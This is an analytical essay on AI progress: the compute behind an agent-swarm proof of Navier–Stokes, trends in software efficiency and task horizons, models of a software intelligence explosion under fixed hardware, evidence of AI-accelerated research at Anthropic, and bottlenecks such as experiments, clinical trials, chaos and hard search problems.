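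OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it started groups of AI agents on some easier problems and all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. About 100 agents working for 50 hours solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that it could solve Navier–Stokes. It moved agents from the other problems to this one, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to an improved version of the model partway through. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

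The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at the same time and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The Euler result took only 5,000 agent-hours. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 41 tokens per second each. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so nearly all of the output came from agents working separately.

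Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI has not published the size of its internal model. If each token used a trillion weights, producing the 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. At a tenth of peak speed, about 270 eight-chip servers could do this computation in 88 hours while drawing just over 3 megawatts. The agents also read papers and one another's messages, which could have at least doubled the computation. Even so, a gigawatt campus could probably run a hundred such efforts at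 once.

It is hard to tell from this one case how much each use of compute contributed. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with 1,000 agents, or with 100,000 agents running an older model. People also chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, and moved resources towards it when the Euler result came in. The task suited many copies unusually well, because one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts is enough and a computer can check it. A company trying to design a better school system could buy the same 130 billion tokens but would have no comparable way to pick out the best proposal.

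### Software that needs less compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down), which compounds to a factor of ten billion over a decade. They also consider a case in which investment stops growing, and better chips and algorithms alone cut the compute cost of a fixed task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. By the same arithmetic, a $6.5 million proof would cost about $6,300 in five years and $6 in ten.

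Prices for using AI models have fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of five to ten a year, and by a factor of 13 a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Part of this fall came from competition between suppliers rather than better technology. Lower prices don't necessarily reduce total spending. In cybersecurity, for instance, attackers and defenders may each respond by using much more AI.

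Ho's best guess, in an article for Epoch AI, is that software improvements reduce the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten each year. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of three. With Ho's figure, effective compute would grow almost 40-fold a year. But Ho's 80% interval runs from two to 50, and the published estimates, with their error ranges, run from 1.1 to 300. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. Some methods also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Ho, Whitfill argues that correcting this could make growth in one of Ho's own estimates up to nine times slower.

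Much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. One technique is distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but the larger model must be trained first, and estimates of software progress usually leave out the compute used to train it.

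### Gains that appear only at large scale

Measured software progress may also depend on growth in hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm as the compute the old algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new one needs. An algorithm is scale-independent if this gain is the same for small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if the gain grows with the size of the run.

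The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Another large gain came from the Chinchilla law, a rule for dividing compute between weights and text. Following it makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more. Smaller improvements added little. One set of changes to the Transformer should have improved efficiency 3.5 times if their separate gains multiplied, but together they improved it only 1.3 times.

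Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months, if one follows the growth in the largest training runs. For runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, they estimate that it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

If investment levelled off, with software efficiency doubling only every 13 months, effective compute would double about every eight months instead of every five and a half. The likely figure lies in between, because better chips would still allow larger training runs for the same money.

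The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to the largest runs requires extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before the article even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Some techniques also stop helping at scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering training data helped small runs and harmed large ones.

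Forethought argues that scale-dependence could make future software progress on fixed hardware either slower or faster than past estimates imply. It would be slower if most past gains needed growing compute. It could be faster if today's much larger clusters have made new algorithms worth using that researchers have not yet found. In either case, a legal limit on the size of training runs would slow software progress more than people have assumed. Suppressing new algorithms while training runs keep growing would also be harder, because a good algorithm's advantage is more obvious in larger runs, even when the implementation is clumsy.

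### Forecasts if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI systems that can do long tasks. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the software, and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and each further gain is harder than the last. (This β is unrelated to the one in the scaling law.)

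Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g_C, the growth rate of the time horizon is

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

where γ is the exponent of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which makes g_Y about 0.89 times g_C. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

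The second equation does not include researchers, human or artificial, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits software progress and labour does not. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI software ever faster without added hardware. In a variant that includes human staff growing at OpenAI's usual rate, but no sudden increase in artificial researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% rather than 50%.

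Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

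Progress since then has been much faster than either path. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months under the old trend. It puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and the old trend would have brought it to only seven hours by November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so at the new rate models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability around September 2027.

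The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the September 2027 date by about four months at the new rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases, so a single exponent such as 0.454 cannot hold exactly over the whole range.

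METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and estimates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If Naam is right, models could take years longer to manage one-month tasks in ordinary research than in METR's tests.

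Growth in compute does not explain why METR's trend sped up. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's computing power gives a doubling time of six to seven months. Better post-training probably accounts for part of the speed-up, and AI systems that help with AI research may account for more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

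If AI labour can speed up software progress this much, the second equation lacks an important input and the seven-year delay is probably too long. The forecast could still be right that horizons grow more slowly when compute grows more slowly. Data from 2026 can't test this, because OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth does not begin until about 2028.

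## Whether AI can keep improving on fixed hardware

AI systems already help develop their successors, but so far only while companies were adding chips very quickly. If a company stopped buying hardware and handed its research to AI, its software would keep improving for a while, because there are nearly always some ways left to use compute more efficiently. In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement would also make the next one come sooner, with no added chips. This would be very fast compared with building hardware, which takes years, because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists.

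### The feedback loop

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these find further ways to improve the software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this workforce could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* By their figures, OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models in one test of AI research wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens count as a researcher's day of work, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that a model as good as a human expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

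Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one, because each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough AI labour to offset the growing difficulty, and slows if r is below one. Their central estimates of r, taken from a study of three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals that together run from 0.4 to 3.2. With the study's average values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

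This calculation leaves out the compute that experiments need. The estimates of r also come from years in which compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues say that this would make the estimates too high for a world with fixed hardware.

### The compute bottleneck

A thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips would have far more ideas to test but no more compute for experiments.

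Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, which sets the pace of software progress. E is experiment compute and L is research labour, both human and artificial. E and L each equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

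In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through an example with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, so a = 0.5. Experiment compute stays at 1 while labour grows. As L becomes enormous, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and leaves F = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Research could therefore go about 30 times as fast as today, but no faster, however many AI researchers the company added and however clever they were. The same formula gives these results for other values of ρ:

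| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. Epoch AI has used the value of −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven only by software would soon end. The less extreme values give similar results for the first tenfold increase in labour, but very different results after a thousandfold increase.

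### When the loop explodes

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the same equation for software progress as the time-horizon forecasts used, with research effort F in place of experiment compute:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers getting in one another's way. The growth rate of A, the software's efficiency, is then

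g = θ × F^λ / A^β

An explosion requires g to keep rising as A rises. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that the number of chips for experiments and the number for running AI researchers are both fixed. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, so L eventually grows at the same rate as A.

If σ is below one, F has a ceiling but A^β does not, so the growth rate eventually falls. The only exception is a negative β, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. In that case a human staff of fixed size could set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

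If σ equals one, the function becomes F = E^a × L^(1−a). With E fixed, F grows as A^(1−a), and the growth rate rises if (1 − a) × λ > β. If σ is above one, labour can replace experiments almost entirely. F then grows in proportion to A, and the condition becomes λ > β, or r = λ/β > 1.

If λ = 1, β = 0.7 and the weights are equal, there is an explosion when σ is above one, because 1 is greater than 0.7, but not when σ is exactly one, because half of 1 is less than 0.7. These conditions describe the long run, however, and a great deal could happen before then. At 32 times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take eleven days, even if progress slowed afterwards.

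### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not every company existed or had usable data in every year, so they had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and compute per employee rose by even more. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

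A company with very large training runs may need larger experiments, because small ones may not show what works at that scale. In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

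The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Training compute also enters the second regression twice, once in the outcome and once as an explanatory variable, so the regression's close fit is partly automatic. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

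The ratio itself may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio would bias σ if the ratio changed over the decade, but if the ratio stayed fixed, the error would only shift the constant in the equation.

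The higher estimate is not very solid either. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one and implies a ceiling of about 325 with equal weights. The study is most useful for showing that the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

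### Ways around the bottleneck

Davidson thinks estimates from studies of manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. In most of those studies the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Reorganising takes human firms years, but fast AI researchers might do it in only weeks.

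AI researchers could run smaller experiments. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can do a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain of this kind raises the ceiling only once. To keep the loop going, researchers would have to keep learning from ever smaller fractions of a full run.

More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability. But they improve the largest training runs by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though this number fell sharply because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. That is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments,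 but weaker evidence that it would continue on fixed hardware, since some of the past gains appeared only because training runs were growing.

AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. They could check the code more carefully before a run, stop a failing run early and think for longer about which idea to try. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight human AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If they are right, talent at the level of the best human researchers would be enough to exceed the 5.7 ceiling that goes with ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show why people in the field doubt the manufacturing figures.

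A thought experiment supports a similar point. Suppose an AI company had today's chips, but its researchers thought and typed at a tenth of the normal speed. Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times slower or if there were a tenth as many. Yet the slow researchers might well have predicted that working at normal speed would be useless because they would lack the compute to benefit from it. People at ordinary companies could be making the same mistake about AI researchers.

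But losing researchers can hurt a company badly even if adding them would help little. With ρ = −1, cutting labour to a tenth reduces the pace to 18% of today's, while ten times the labour raises it only 1.8-fold. Companies also choose today's balance of researchers and chips by weighing the cost of one against the other. The thought experiment shows that labour matters a lot at present, but that is consistent with every row of the table.

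Davidson gives the toy example of AI researchers who do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so need no experiments, to show that labour could in principle replace compute entirely. This wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because AI researchers also run on chips and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than a program would.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute would not hold back an intelligence explosion until its late stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

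### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research productivity must rise each time models improve by a given amount. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of software growth) > 1

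The estimated return to research is about one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. One unit of software growth multiplies efficiency by e (about 2.7) and adds about 6.5 points. The gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers was not clearly above zero. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overstate such effects and engineers' time is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

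An acceleration could also be real but short-lived. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to nothing, training would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind, mostly in work whose results are easy to check.

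In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, research is still held up by the tasks that humans have to do. An intelligence explosion needs both to grow fast enough compared with research inputs.

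Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from time horizons. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The resulting return is 3.45, and it only needs to exceed one. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so the faster growth in time horizons that METR has measured since then would not change the result much. Tadepalli also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceed one.

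A more direct measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve equal improvements. Agents tend to do better on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. A first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already cut the time to 86 seconds, and each further 1% reduction takes them about 16 hours of work, valued at roughly $2,500. After more than $10,000 of spending on AI agents, their horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains.

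In most of these runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. The agents had four servers to themselves throughout and probably wasted much of that compute, so better management would lower the share. Still, the agents' thinking cost much less than their experiments, and running more agents would have required many more servers. Newer models may do considerably better.

### What the acceleration at Anthropic shows

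The best evidence that AI is already helping to improve AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

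METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so software must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and σ is one, labour must have risen by a factor of four to nine, the square of the software speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.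 Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. If ρ is −0.4 instead (σ ≈ 0.7), tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times the labour, even before adjusting for the loss of easy ideas.

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Experiment compute could still be a factor, because a company can expand it separately. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reason to expand it, because researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI assistance and extra compute multiplied the two inputs by the same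 factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting acceleration. Applying this percentage to METR's 80% puts AI's share at 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

Large-scale reasoning training may also explain the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a very similar change, but not until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later. METR's lower estimate for all developers together fits this explanation, although METR offers others, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

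If Anthropic's experiment compute had merely continued on its earlier trend, the acceleration would be evidence about σ. A two- to threefold speedup in software progress from AI labour alone would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling of two and would make the lowest estimates of ρ unlikely. It would still be compatible with ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of 5.7. If experiment compute grew faster than before, even the ceiling of two could be right, because the ceiling rises in proportion to compute.

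Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This matters for the coming year, since Anthropic will presumably keep adding chips. But it is weak evidence about fixed hardware, because a company whose compute keeps growing may never reach the limit that would stop its progress if that growth ended. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where AI can most easily check its own work, so progress on broader abilities may not have sped up as much.

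An AI company could test the bottleneck directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, with AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone barely helped but doubling both helped a lot, σ would be close to zero, and a company with fixed hardware would gain little from adding AI researchers.

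## What more computation cannot replace

AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on the same kind of chips as the AI systems doing the research. Projects in medicine, engineering or government also need patients, measurements, materials and permission. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, says people often assume that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. If they are right, a shortage of anything but compute would hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it.

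### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects both this view and the opposite one, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays fixed, which economists would call the marginal return to intelligence. It helps very little if something else is the bottleneck.

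Amodei lists five other things that can hold a project back. The outside world has its own speed, and cells don't grow faster when the biologist studying them is more intelligent. The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics. Finally, physical laws set limits.

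Physical laws are the only absolute limit. Given time, an intelligent system could design an experiment on cells to replace one on animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. In an online discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubts that anyone can be confident the other bottlenecks will hold, since there may be ways to speed up or avoid them.

### Waiting for experiments

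In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same formula, Amdahl's law, applies to any project in which only some of the work gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. A ten-year project that includes two years of unavoidable experiments has f = 0.2. If AI does the other eight years' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 years, and if a thousand times as fast, two years and three days. The project as a whole can never go more than five times as fast unless the experiments get shorter.

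Amodei expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up tenfold only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most 10% of the time it takes now, and a hundredfold only if waiting takes up at most 1%. But Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast as 100 years in one. The two views are consistent because many projects can run side by side, even though the law limits how soon each one can finish.

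Parallel experiments can also shorten a single project. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the highest concentration of a chemical that a cell culture tolerates, out of 1,024 equally likely levels, and each test takes a month. If it runs one test at a time and halves the range after each, it needs ten tests and ten months. With 31 tests at a time, it needs 62 tests and two months. Running 1,023 tests at once would take only one month, but saving those nine months would require about 100 times as many cultures, so speed makes other resources more important here. A more intelligent experimenter would still need ten tests unless they knew something about the answer beforehand, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 levels.

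The argument that biology lacks ideas more than experiments rests mostly on history. Amodei notes that the same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This example is weakened by the fact that part of the delay was a wait for data. Biologists recognised CRISPR as a likely immune system only around 2005, when DNA databases held enough virus sequences for them to notice that parts of CRISPR matched.

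### A drug that took 18 months to find

In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Phase 3 is the large final test before approval. The company's AI software chose the protein to target and designed the molecule. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, finding the drug candidate took 18 months, and the first small tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

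In the next trial, Phase 2a, 54 patients took the drug and 17 took a placebo. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But only 18 patients were on that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. Phase 3 will therefore follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company dosed the first of them in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

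If this last stage takes three and a half years, it and the first 30 months total 72 months, not counting Phase 2. If AI had found the drug instantly instead of in 18 months, the project would still have taken 54 months, making it only 1.3 times as fast.

Better-designed drugs could shorten the trials too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they do. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. But observing how patients are doing after a year still takes a year, however good the drug is. Trials also need many patients to detect rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side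 effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial must give the drug to about 3,000 people.

Simulation might replace some of this testing. If it replaced half of the unavoidable experiments in the ten-year project, f would fall to 0.1 and the maximum speed-up would rise from five to ten. But a simulated lung reflects only what biologists already know and what their data contain, and drugs often fail because of something nobody knew. Regulators would have little reason to trust a simulator in place of Phase 3 until it had correctly predicted the results of many real trials, and those trials would take years.

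### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by ε₀ and errors grow at the rate λ, the error after time t is ε₀ × e^(λt). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ, so it lasts for

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / ε₀)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times as precisely would extend the forecast by about 20 days, the time errors take to double ten times, and measuring it a million times as precisely would extend it by only about 40 days.

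Even a large increase in compute extends weather forecasts by only days. A weather model with a grid ten times finer in all three dimensions also needs time steps a tenth as long, so it takes 10,000 times the compute. Cutting the starting error to a tenth would also require better instruments, and even then the forecast would last only about a week longer. In the real atmosphere, the gain would be smaller because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones.

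How much chaos matters depends on the system. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but an error in predicting them takes around five million years to grow by a factor of e, so engineers planning a space mission can ignore the chaos.

Many goals don't need a precise forecast. A city that cannot predict next summer's rainfall can build a reservoir large enough for a dry year, and a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by correcting the temperature whenever it drifts. But these methods use resources in place of foresight. The reservoir needs land and concrete, and the thermostat needs a heater powerful enough for the coldest night.

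### Hard search problems

More compute barely helps with some problems, even though solving them requires no patients or instruments. Solving the satisfiability problem means finding values for n true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Trying every combination takes 2^n checks, so a thousandfold increase in compute allows for only about ten more variables (log₂ 1,000).

If each check takes 1,000 operations, all the AI chips in the world in March 2026, running at peak speed for a year, could try about 2^89 combinations, enough to cover every combination of 89 two-valued variables. A thousand times as many chips could handle 99 variables. A ten-billionfold increase in effective compute, which would take a decade on current trends, would raise the number to 122.

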